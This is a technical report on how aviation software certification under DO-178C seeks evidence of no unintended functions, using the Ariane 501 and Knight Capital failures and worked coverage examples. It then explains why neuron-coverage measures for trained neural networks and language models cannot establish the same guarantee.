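# Demonstrating that a trained model has no unintended functions

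## Why certified software must do nothing beyond its requirements

An unintended function is anything an implementation does that its requirements do not call for. Engineers who write aircraft software, where a fault can kill people, must give a regulator evidence that their program does what its requirements say and nothing else. The industry has a settled method for hand-written programs. Engineers trace every piece of code back to the requirement that called for it, then look for code that no test written from the requirements has run. A trained model gets its behaviour from a procedure that adjusts numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, and it has no pieces that engineers could trace this way. How far anyone can demonstrate that such a model has no unintended functions is an open problem for aviation regulators. It has also become a concern for researchers who want to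 verify that capable AI systems pursue the aims their developers gave them.

### The aim in the aviation standard

The best-known wording of the aim is in DO-178C, the standard that makers of airborne software follow to get it approved. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which numbers it ED-12C. The current edition dates from 2011. Under Section 6.1, verification is meant to establish that the executable code satisfies the software requirements, which the standard equates with intended function, and to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Cofer (2020), an engineer at Collins Aerospace who served on the committee behind the standard, wrote in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that assurance means showing both that things work and that there are no surprises.

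DO-178C needs its clause about unintended functionality because the standard contains no safety analysis of its own. A separate process, the system safety assessment, works out what could go wrong with the aircraft and turns the results into requirements for the software team. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, spelled out the reasoning that the standard leaves implicit. If the requirements include everything needed for safety, then software that meets them is safe, and the software team can concentrate on correctness. This inference holds only if the software also does nothing beyond the requirements. A program can meet every requirement and still have an extra function that the safety assessors never considered.

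A companion volume, DO-248C, answers frequently asked questions about the standard. Question 43 concerns the purpose of structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of a program's structure ran during the tests that engineers wrote from its requirements. According to the answer, the analysis helps to establish how thorough the tests were, supplies evidence that verification reached as deep into the code as the software's level requires, and offers "a means to support demonstration of absence of unintended functions". *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), from NASA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reprints the fuller reasoning from an earlier edition of the volume. Code that a programmer wrote without a link to any requirement may escape every test based on the requirements,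 and such code could affect safety. The committee chose coverage analysis as a technically feasible way to close that gap. It claimed only that tests confirming all the intended functions, together with an analysis showing that all the code is reachable and adequately tested, give "a greater level of confidence" that nothing unintended is present.

How much of this work a developer must do depends on the software's assurance level. DO-178B, the 1992 edition, introduced five levels, and the safety assessment assigns one to each piece of software according to how bad its failure would be. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, which normally means the loss of the aircraft. An example is the code that moves the control surfaces of a fly-by-wire airliner. Level B covers hazardous failures, Level C major ones and Level D minor ones. At Level E, a failure has no effect on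 safety, and the standard sets no objectives. Higher levels have more objectives and stricter coverage analysis.

### Two cases of surplus function

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss to a software function that served no purpose at the time.

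The function was part of the inertial reference system, which measures the launcher's attitude and movement. Before lift-off, the system's software aligns it by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The calculation assumes the launcher is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 5 it ran for about 40 seconds of flight. More than ten years before, engineers on earlier Ariane models had worried about a hold in the last seconds of the countdown, after which a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more. They therefore let the alignment continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the software would stay common with the earlier models.

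During those 40 seconds the alignment code converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number was too large. The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload under 80 per cent. They argued that physical limits or a wide margin made overflow impossible for the other three. They were wrong about this variable, and no one tested the unit on the Ariane 5 trajectory. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one, which ran identical software, followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed active unit as flight data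 and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. The Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment at lift-off, and it added that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed."

The alignment code did trace to a requirement, but that requirement no longer served a purpose. A search for code without a requirement would have missed the code. Tracing code to requirements protects a system only to the extent that someone keeps checking whether the requirements are still needed.

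The other case comes from finance, where no standard like DO-178C applied. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges, mistakenly bought and sold millions of shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US securities regulator, the SEC, reports that Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where it remained "present and callable". Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

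In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange trading programme. The code was to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened, those seven handled the flagged orders properly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. The router generated over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders within about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to stop the trades removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Before the opening, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12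 million to settle the charges.

Power Peg ran again nine years after its last use, and during those years ordinary testing of the router's current functions would have shown nothing wrong.

### Coverage analysis on a ten-line program

A small invented example shows how an engineer finds code of this sort. A program sounds a horn when an aircraft descends with its wheels up, and it has two requirements. The horn shall sound while the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and its landing gear is not locked down (R1). The horn shall be silent at all other times (R2).

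```
 1  function gear_horn(height, gear_locked, code)
 2      horn := OFF
 3      if height < 1000 and not gear_locked then
 4          horn := ON
 5      end if
 6      if code = 7 then
 7          horn := OFF
 8      end if
 9      return horn
10  end function
```

The input `code` is a number from a cockpit keypad and is normally 0. Lines 6 to 8 silence the horn when somebody has entered a 7, and neither requirement covers this. When `code` is 7, the horn stays quiet at 200 feet with the wheels up.

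Testers use R1 and R2, not the code, to choose inputs and determine the expected result of each test. Since the requirements do not mention a keypad, the testers leave it at 0.

| Test | height | gear_locked | code | Expected horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | no | 0 | ON (R1) |
| 2 | 500 | yes | 0 | OFF (R2) |
| 3 | 3,000 | no | 0 | OFF (R2) |

The program passes all three tests. Each requirement has a test, so requirements coverage is complete. The developer has to establish this before measuring how much of the code ran. The standard has three measures of that, which differ in strictness.

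Statement coverage requires that every statement run at least once. The program has six executable statements, on lines 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. Test 1 runs five of them, and no test runs line 7. Statement coverage is a weak measure. If the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and` on line 3, test 1 would still pass and would still cover every statement up to line 5. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line example in which a single input runs every statement but does not reveal this error.

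Decision coverage requires that every entry and exit point of the program run and that every decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve this for the decision on line 3, but the decision on line 6 has only been false. Decision coverage also has a weakness, because the program would still pass tests 1 and 2 if line 3 checked the gear and ignored the altitude.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires that each condition in a decision take both values and be shown to affect the outcome independently. Line 3 has two conditions, one on height and one on the gear. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear and have different outcomes. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the height and also have different outcomes, so these three tests suffice for line 3. In general, a decision with n separate inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination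 takes 2ⁿ.

Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of the logical expressions in five Level A units from airliners. About 16,500 of the roughly 20,000 expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, whereas MC/DC needs a minimum of 37 tests. According to Holloway, the committee wanted full exploration of the logic in Level A software but accepted that this was impractical, so it adopted MC/DC, a technique from hardware logic testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried on software. Level A software now needs MC/DC, Level B needs decision coverage, Level C needs statement coverage, and Level D needs no structural coverage.

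The horn program has a gap at line 7 by any of the three measures. One could try to close it by reading the code, seeing that a 7 produces silence, and writing a test that enters 7 and expects silence. Such a test can hardly fail, because its expected result comes from the code it is supposed to check. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the committee's answer that this kind of testing, called structural testing, does not meet the objective. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes between the last two editions, DO-178C now states explicitly that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage. Somebody also has to compare each line's behaviour with the requirement it traces to, rather than just run the line.

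So the engineer has to find out why line 7 exists, and the answer decides what happens next.

The testers may have overlooked a third requirement, that the crew can silence the horn with a 7. In that case the tests are incomplete, so the testers write the missing test from the requirement, run it, and measure coverage again.

The designers may also have wanted the function without anyone writing it down. The requirements are then incomplete, and the remedy is to write the missing requirement, pass it to the safety assessors, and test it. This is the most useful outcome of the exercise, because the assessors can now judge a design decision that was hidden. They may well reject it, for example if it lets a keypad entry disable a warning at 200 feet.

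Line 7 may instead be left over from a keypad that the manufacturer dropped years ago, with its input now permanently wired to 0. The line is then dead code. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, a standards group on weaknesses in programming languages, quotes a definition of dead code as executable code that cannot run in any operational configuration and traces to no requirement. The group warns that code that never runs may be a sign of a coding error, and that an intruder can make the program jump to it. The developer removes the line and checks what the removal affects.

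If the keypad still works, a pilot could trigger the line, so it is not dead in that sense. DO-178C therefore introduced a wider term, extraneous code, for any code or data that results from an error, whether or not it can run. The developer must remove it as well. The only exception, according to the 2012 guide, is that extraneous code may stay in the source files if the developer shows that none of it reaches the executable program and has procedures that keep it out of future releases.

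Finally, the line may be deactivated code, which is there on purpose but not meant to work in this aircraft. Perhaps mechanics use it in the hangar, or an aircraft model sold to another customer has the keypad. According to Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, the response is to show that the code will execute in some configuration. The developer then tests it in that configuration. If the code should never run in service, the developer has to show that nothing can trigger it by accident. Power Peg fits here better than under dead code, because Knight chose to leave it on the servers. But Knight had no procedure for checking that it still worked, and nothing to stop a reused flag from triggering it.

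Practice outside civil aviation is somewhat looser. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* also includes in dead code any code that runs but whose result is never used. NASA allows a project to keep unused code if an engineering analysis describes what the code would do and explains why leaving it in poses no risk to the mission.

### What full coverage leaves open

Holloway's list of the claims that the standard and its companion make for coverage analysis includes the claim that it identifies unintended functions in the software. This is stronger than the committee's own claim, which is about confidence, and there are grounds for preferring the weaker one. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook*, a report for the FAA, picture requirements and implementation as two overlapping areas. The part of the requirements outside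 the implementation is function that the programmers failed to build. Tests derived from the requirements generally expose it, while coverage analysis generally does not. The part of the implementation outside the requirements is generally exposed by coverage analysis and missed by those tests. Within the overlap, some function is correct and some is not. For most of the regions in their analysis, Chilenski and Kurtz conclude that coverage analysis is not guaranteed to find the faults.

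A second version of the horn program shows how an unintended function can go undetected despite complete coverage. This version has no keypad, and the programmer now stores the height in tenths of a foot as a 16-bit integer.

```
 1  function gear_horn(height, gear_locked)
 2      horn := OFF
 3      tenths := int16(10 * height)
 4      if tenths < 10000 and not gear_locked then
 5          horn := ON
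 6      end if
 7      return horn
 8  end function
```

The three tests from before still pass. They put 5,000, 5,000 and 30,000 into `tenths`, every statement runs, the decision comes out both ways, and each condition changes the outcome on its own. Coverage is complete even by the Level A measure, and every line has a requirement. But when the aircraft climbs to 3,300 feet with its gear retracted, as it will on every flight, ten times the height is 33,000, which exceeds the limit of 32,767. On a processor that wraps such values around, `tenths` becomes −32,536. That is less than 10,000, so the horn sounds until the aircraft passes about 7,550 feet.

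The same kind of conversion, with the same limit, raised an error on Ariane 501 instead of wrapping around as this one does. A careful tester who tried a cruising altitude would catch the fault at once, and DO-178C does call for tests at abnormal and extreme values, but nothing in the coverage report would prompt the tester to try that altitude. In the first program, one could remove the surplus behaviour by deleting its line, but here it comes from a necessary line that computes an unwanted result for a range of inputs.

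Coverage measured on the source code can also mislead because the aircraft runs the compiler's output. Chilenski and Kurtz discuss the tables that compilers build for object-oriented languages, which the running program uses to look up which version of a routine to call. These tables do not appear in the source, so source coverage does not show whether the tests exercised them. For Level A software, a separate DO-178C objective requires the developer to verify any generated code that does not trace directly to the source.

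### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program that computes its output from a large set of adjustable numbers. Cofer describes an aviation example that takes the brightness of each pixel in camera images and estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, so that the steering can correct for it.

Between the two are layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Its output is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). This kind of neuron is called a ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and is among the most common. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron passes on 4 and is said to be on. For the inputs 1 and 3, the sum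 is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it passes on 0 and is said to be off. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A single layer of 50 neurons that receives 100 numbers has 5,050 weights and biases, and useful networks have far more.

These values come from training, not from a programmer. The engineers assemble examples, which here are images paired with the true distance from the centreline. The weights start at random. The training program runs the network on a batch of images and computes the loss, a single number measuring how far the network's answers are from the true distances, such as the average squared error. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats these steps many thousands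 of times.

The result is a short piece of ordinary code, which multiplies, adds and compares with zero, plus a long list of numbers. The code is easy to trace to its purpose, and processing a single image runs practically all of it, so code coverage reveals little about a network. Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* contrasts machine learning with conventional software, where engineers associate unintended behaviour with an identifiable feature such as particular lines of code. In machine learning, unintended behaviour may emerge from the data, and an input unlike those in training may activate a new combination of neurons and produce an unexpected output.

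Engineers test a network on examples held out of training, because it can fit its training images very closely and still do badly on new ones. With 10,000 images, they might train on 8,000 and measure the error on the other 2,000. If the estimates for those 2,000 are off by half a metre on average, that is a fair forecast of the average error on further images taken under the same conditions, with the same camera and at the same airports.

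## Why a trained network has no dead code to find

An average error of half a metre on held-out images leaves open what else the network does. For the horn program, engineers had a separate way to look for surplus behaviour, which was to ask why line 7 had not run. The step from unexercised code to surplus function, which *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015), a paper on testing ordinary software, also describes, rests on four premises:

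1. Every behaviour sits in some identifiable piece of the program's structure.
2. Every piece that belongs in the program traces to a requirement.
3. A surplus piece stays unexercised when the requirements-based tests run.
4. Removing a surplus piece leaves the intended function intact.

Line 7 satisfies all four premises. The unwanted silence comes from that line alone, neither requirement calls for it, no test ran it, and the program still meets R1 and R2 after someone deletes it. The version of the horn program with the 16-bit overflow broke the premise about location, because its surplus behaviour came from a line that the program needs. This happens occasionally in hand-written code, but in a trained network there is no reason to expect anything else, and the other premises can hardly be applied to surplus behaviour that has no location of its own.

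### Two neurons and an irrelevant input

A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. It has two inputs, a and s, and one requirement, that the output shall be 2a. The input s is irrelevant, as the brightness of the sky might be in a camera image. Let a lie between 0.1 and 1 and s between −1 and 1. The network computes

ReLU(a + s) + ReLU(a − s)

where ReLU(x) is max(0, x), as before. Call the two neurons the plus neuron and the minus neuron, after the sign that each gives to s. While s is smaller in size than a, both neurons are on and the output is (a + s) + (a − s) = 2a, so s cancels out. Training on examples of this kind could well stop at this network, because the loss is already zero and there is nothing left to correct.

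A tester who writes one test from the requirement might choose a = 1 and s = 0. Each neuron passes on 1, and the output is 2, as it should be. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated by at least one test input, is 100 per cent after this single test. Yet at a = 0.2 and s = 1, the output is 1.2 instead of the required 0.4.

| a | s | Plus neuron | Minus neuron | Output | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
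| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 (off) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0 (off) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

In the third row, the plus neuron adds a and s, as it does on every input where the network is right. The error occurs because the minus neuron is off and no longer cancels s. Neither neuron contains the unwanted behaviour, and neither can be removed. Without the minus neuron, the network computes ReLU(a + s), which varies with s even on ordinary inputs and gives 1 at a = 1 and s = 0, half the required value.

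The fault could be located in the two weights on s, since setting both to zero makes the network compute 2 × ReLU(a), which is correct. But this repair depends on s being a separate input. If the network instead receives two sensor readings, u = a + s and v = a − s, the required output is u + v and the network computes ReLU(u) + ReLU(v). It fails in exactly the same situations as before, but both weights are now 1, and the intended function needs both of them. Camera images resemble the two sensor readings in this respect, because a shadow or haze alters the same pixels that show the runway.

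### Tracing weights to requirements

Tracing does not work in this network either. All its weights help to produce 2a, so an engineer could truthfully link each one to the requirement. The trace would be complete but useless, because the same weights also produce the 1.2.

Larger networks add the problem that nobody knows what a given weight is for. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map learned parameters to specific functions of the model. They also examine DO-178C's provision for parameter data items, which are files, such as configuration tables, that influence how software behaves without changing its executable code. A file of weights seems to fit this description, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour of the executable code that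 results from the file's contents. This is practical for a short table, but Dmitriev and colleagues deem it impossible for a large network.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that weights come from examples, so tracing a weight to a requirement would first require tracing the examples to that requirement. Tracing the examples is sensible, but it does not identify surplus weights, because each weight is the result of many small training steps, and every batch of examples contributed to some of those steps. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed linking each neuron to the input features that activate it. They achieved this only partially in their own case study, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features.

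### Coverage measures for neurons

Ordinary code coverage can reveal surplus structure only if tests leave that structure unexercised, but a single image runs practically all of a network's code. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a measurement of 100 per cent code coverage from one randomly picked input, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network that a test could leave uncovered.

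Pei and colleagues made the first proposal, neuron coverage, in their 2017 testing framework DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered once some test input drives its output above a threshold the tester chooses. One ordinary input can cover every neuron, as in the two-neuron network.

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, divides the space more finely. Its k-multisection coverage takes the range between the lowest and highest values that each neuron reached on the training data, splits it into k sections, and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts values above the training maximum or below the minimum, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the maximum. Suppose the two-neuron network had s = 0 throughout training, so that both neurons ranged from 0.1 to 1. With k = 10, ten tests that hold s at 0 and raise a step by step reach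 all ten sections of both neurons, and the network passes every test. Testing outside the range may not help either. At a = 1 and s = 0.5, the plus neuron rises to 1.5, above its training maximum, and the output is still correct.

Requiring every neuron to be on in some test and off in another does expose the fault. With a at least 0.1, the minus neuron turns off only when s reaches a. Once s exceeds a, the output is a + s, which is more than 2a, so the test fails. The same holds for the plus neuron when s is negative. Only a test with s exactly equal to a or −a would miss the fault.

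The method succeeds here partly by luck. If a could also be 0, the test a = 0 and s = 0 would switch both neurons off and return the correct output of 0. The test a = 1 and s = 0 switches both neurons on and also passes. Together, these two tests would exercise every neuron both on and off but miss the fault, which lies in the two combinations where one neuron is on and the other is off.

An activation pattern is which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. Within one pattern the network reduces to a single linear formula, because each neuron either passes on its sum or contributes nothing. In the example the formula is 2a when both neurons are on and a + s when only the plus neuron is. The formula can be correct in one pattern and wrong in another, so a tester who relied on coverage alone would have to test every pattern. Two neurons have four patterns, and n neurons have up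 to 2ⁿ. For the layer of 50 neurons with 100 inputs described earlier, 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If the 50 sets of weights are linearly independent, every pattern has an input that produces it, although many of these inputs may lie outside the range that the sensors can deliver. At a hundred tests a second, one test per pattern would take about 357,000 years. The on-and-off requirement could be met with two tests, one with all the neurons on and one with all of them off.

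A hand-written program with fifty independent `if` statements also has 2⁵⁰ paths, and nobody tests them all. Engineers accept this because each branch has its own requirement and a reviewer can read the code to see why two branches do not interfere with each other. Individual neurons have no requirements of their own, and a reviewer cannot rule out interference between them by reading the network.

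According to Cheng and colleagues, MC/DC is either trivial or intractable for a neural network, depending on the activation function. If the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the code has no branches and one test satisfies MC/DC. If they use ReLU, every neuron contains a branch, and MC/DC becomes intractable because the branching possibilities grow exponentially. Strictly, it is the number of branch combinations that grows exponentially, and MC/DC doesn't require testing them all. Each ReLU decision has only one condition, so MC/DC read literally requires only that each neuron be on once and off once, which is too little for the reason just given.

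*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapts MC/DC to neural networks. An early version, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), starts from the observation that a network's control flow does not represent what it learned in training. MC/DC requires a test suite to show each condition affecting the outcome on its own. The adapted criteria treat a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Sign-sign coverage requires two test inputs between which the condition neuron is the only one in its layer to switch on or off, and the decision neuron switches too. The other criteria in this family of four accept a large enough change in value in place of a switch.

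On the two-neuron network, a criterion of this kind works even when a can be 0. If only one neuron switches between two tests, one of those tests must have one neuron on and the other off, which is where the network fails. With 50 neurons in the earlier layer, however, the criterion requires such a pair for only one of the 2⁴⁹ possible settings of the other 49, so it can miss a fault that needs a particular combination of several neurons. Other proposed criteria cover combinations directly, but taking the 50 neurons three at a time gives 19,600 groups with eight states each, or 156,800 states to reach in a single small layer. In its review of the criteria, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) classed combination coverage and path coverage, which follows chains of neurons through successive layers, as requiring exponentially growing computation and left both out of its experiments.

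### Experiments on network coverage

Experiments have to establish whether these measures detect anything, and most of them use adversarial examples as the faults to be detected. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model's answer wrong. Adversarial examples are easy to count, but they are a narrower target than unintended functions in general.

Early results looked good because test suites that reached high coverage also found many errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues offered another explanation. In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while the available natural inputs were very sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples will therefore reach new parts of the space and find errors at the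 same time. Li and colleagues concluded that the search probably explained the errors, and that the high coverage was a by-product of the search.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to existing attack algorithms to push the generated inputs to activate more neurons. Test suites with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and produced answers more skewed towards particular classes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the coverage deliberately.

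Other studies from the same period had similar results. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained models on inputs from a coverage-driven generator. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the models did not improve in step with coverage, and the generator was less effective than a standard gradient-based attack. The analogue of MC/DC did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for one image classifier, the rank correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial inputs was −0.54, so sets with more errors tended to have lower coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*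 (2022) reports that many existing measures respond neither to the functional diversity of a test suite nor to its ability to detect defects. It describes plans for new measures based on more meaningful structures, such as activation patterns, which would bring back the count of 2ⁿ.

Researchers still kept adding coverage criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists them by year from DeepXplore into 2024. One later idea is that neuron states rarely seen with familiar inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs, so they deserve targeted tests.

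NLC, a prominent successor from 2023, drops thresholds and measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and vary together across the test suite. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether this is a coverage measure. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so a larger test suite scores lower. The proposed remedy in NLC is to ignore any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order changed the value by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot know when to stop. It is less useful than statement coverage for finding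 surplus function, because statement coverage lists the lines that did not run and NLC gives only a number.

Kim and colleagues also object to treating coverage and fault-finding as the same thing, since a test suite made up only of extreme cases may find many faults and cover little. The point is fair, and it means the correlation of −0.54 does not by itself prove that sign-sign coverage is a poor measure of thoroughness. But it does not justify inferring from full coverage that a network has no surplus function, because that inference requires uncovered structure to be a sign of trouble.

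Ren and colleagues tested that connection on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In one set, small changes to letters or words, such as "Htow" for "How", didn't change the model's answer. In the other, similar changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", flipped it. Adding either set to the original inputs raised most of the coverage measures. Across 33 combinations of criterion and model type, the set that flipped answers raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless set (the paper gives 0.28 in one place and 0.32 in another). In the model family that includes Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 0.216 with the harmless inputs and by 0.221 with the damaging ones. A tester could use these figures to tell that the inputs were new, but hardly to tell whether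 the model got them wrong.

The same study found some uses for coverage. It was higher for test suites with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33 cases, and for more varied suites in 44 of 56. The second result assumes that noisy copies of a few inputs are less varied than an equal number of originals. Kim and colleagues had criticised this assumption in the work on NLC, because the network may respond to such copies in varied ways.

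Using coverage to guide test generation also helped a little. Starting from 1,000 inputs, Ren and colleagues produced 10,000 variants by each method. Random changes gave 1,589 adversarial examples and guidance by neuron coverage gave 1,604, a difference that could easily be chance, since a count this size varies by about 37 between runs. Combining three criteria gave 2,045 but took about 265 seconds of extra computation. That gain is useful for finding errors, but it gives testers no point at which they can conclude that none are left.

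### Silent neurons and prunable weights

Two features of networks resemble dead code more closely. One is a neuron that never activates. Suppose a neuron has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −3, and its two inputs always lie between 0 and 1. Its sum is at most −1, so it is always off. This proves that the neuron cannot contribute, which is close to the part of DO-178C's definition of dead code that covers code that cannot run. Removing the neuron changes no output, so the network has the same unintended functions as before. The proof also holds only for the stated input range. If a faulty sensor delivers 2 and 2, the neuron turns on, much as a reused flag reactivated Power Peg.

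Usually an engineer has no proof and knows only that a neuron was silent in every test. The neuron may be useless, or it may respond to something the tests did not contain. In the runway network, it could be part of the response to snow, with all the test images taken in summer, or part of a response that nobody wants. The engineer could settle such a question about line 7 by asking the designers and reading the old requirements, but nobody wrote the neuron and no requirement describes it. Deleting it may therefore remove an unintended function or an intended one, and the test results would be the same either way.

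Whether a neuron in a language model counts as inactive depends partly on how the tester defines inactivity. Many language models, including Llama-2, use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so a neuron's output is rarely exactly zero and the tester has to pick a threshold. On the same 5,000 inputs, Ren and colleagues measured a neuron coverage for Llama-2 of 0.966 at a threshold of 0.25, 0.603 at 0.5 and 0.371 at 0.75, so the share of neurons counted as inactive rose from about 3 per cent to about 63 per cent. They also averaged each neuron's activity over the whole text, so a neuron that responds strongly to one rare word in a long passage can count as inactive.

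Dead code also resembles weights that engineers can prune, meaning set to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Developers routinely do this to make networks smaller and faster, often by removing the weights closest to zero. MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for writing safe programs in the C language, defines dead code as any operation that runs but whose removal would not affect the program's behaviour. Prunable weights come closer to that definition than to DO-178C's, which they don't meet because the network uses them in its calculations.

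*Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2022) explains why nobody can prove that a program is free of dead code. A developer can prove that all code is reachable by running all of it. To prove that none of it is dead, the developer would have to delete each combination of operations in turn and show that the shortened program behaves differently on some input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.

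Combinations of deletions matter for networks too, as the two-neuron example shows in its original form, with a and s as separate inputs. At a = 1 and s = 0.5, deleting the weight on s in the plus neuron changes the output from 2 to 1.5, and deleting it in the minus neuron changes the output to 2.5. A procedure that tries one weight at a time would keep both. Deleting both leaves the output at 2 and also fixes the fault at a = 0.2. If s = 0 throughout the test data, all of these deletions look harmless, and a procedure that stops after deleting one weight introduces a new error.

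Engineers who prune a network also apply a weaker test than MISRA's. They check that average accuracy on held-out data stays about the same, which allows the behaviour on particular inputs to change a good deal. Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 held-out runway images show snow, and that pruning raises the error on those 10 from half a metre to 5 metres but leaves the error on the others at half a metre. The average error goes from 0.50 to about 0.52 metres. So a successful pruning shows that the average on the held-out data depended little on the removed weights. Those weights may have implemented a shortcut, a safeguard for rare conditions, or nothing of interest, and the same held-out test is the only check on the weights that remain. Durand and colleagues list pruning among the changes that can alter a model's performance when developers move it to an aircraft's computer, and they verify the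 model again after the move.

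## What "unintended" means when the specification is a set of examples

An engineer who prunes the runway network cannot tell whether the deleted weights implemented a shortcut or a safeguard, partly because nobody has written down how the network should behave in every condition. For the horn program, R1 and R2 specified the correct output for every height and gear position, so silence at 200 feet with the wheels up was unintended, whatever the programmer had in mind. The developers of a learned model usually have only a few sentences of requirements and a large set of examples. They need to know what would count as an unintended function before they can demonstrate that the model has none.

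### Four definitions

This report has so far used the definition from certification practice, in which a function is unintended if the written requirements do not specify it. Two engineers who disagree about line 7 can settle it by reading R1 and R2. But the definition depends on the quality of the requirements. The alignment function on Ariane 5 counted as intended because an obsolete requirement still specified it.

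One could instead define an unintended function as one that goes against what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. People ordinarily use the word this way, and the definition covers cases that the written specification doesn't. But designers may disagree with each other, and on many inputs they have no preference until a surprising output prompts them to form one.

If the examples are the specification, we might call a behaviour unintended when the training data do not support it. On a strict reading, the data support only the answers they contain, so every answer to a new image is unintended. A looser reading is that they support any rule that does well on new inputs from the same source, which we can test with held-out data.

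The last definition looks at consequences. Surplus behaviour matters only if its impact is unacceptable.

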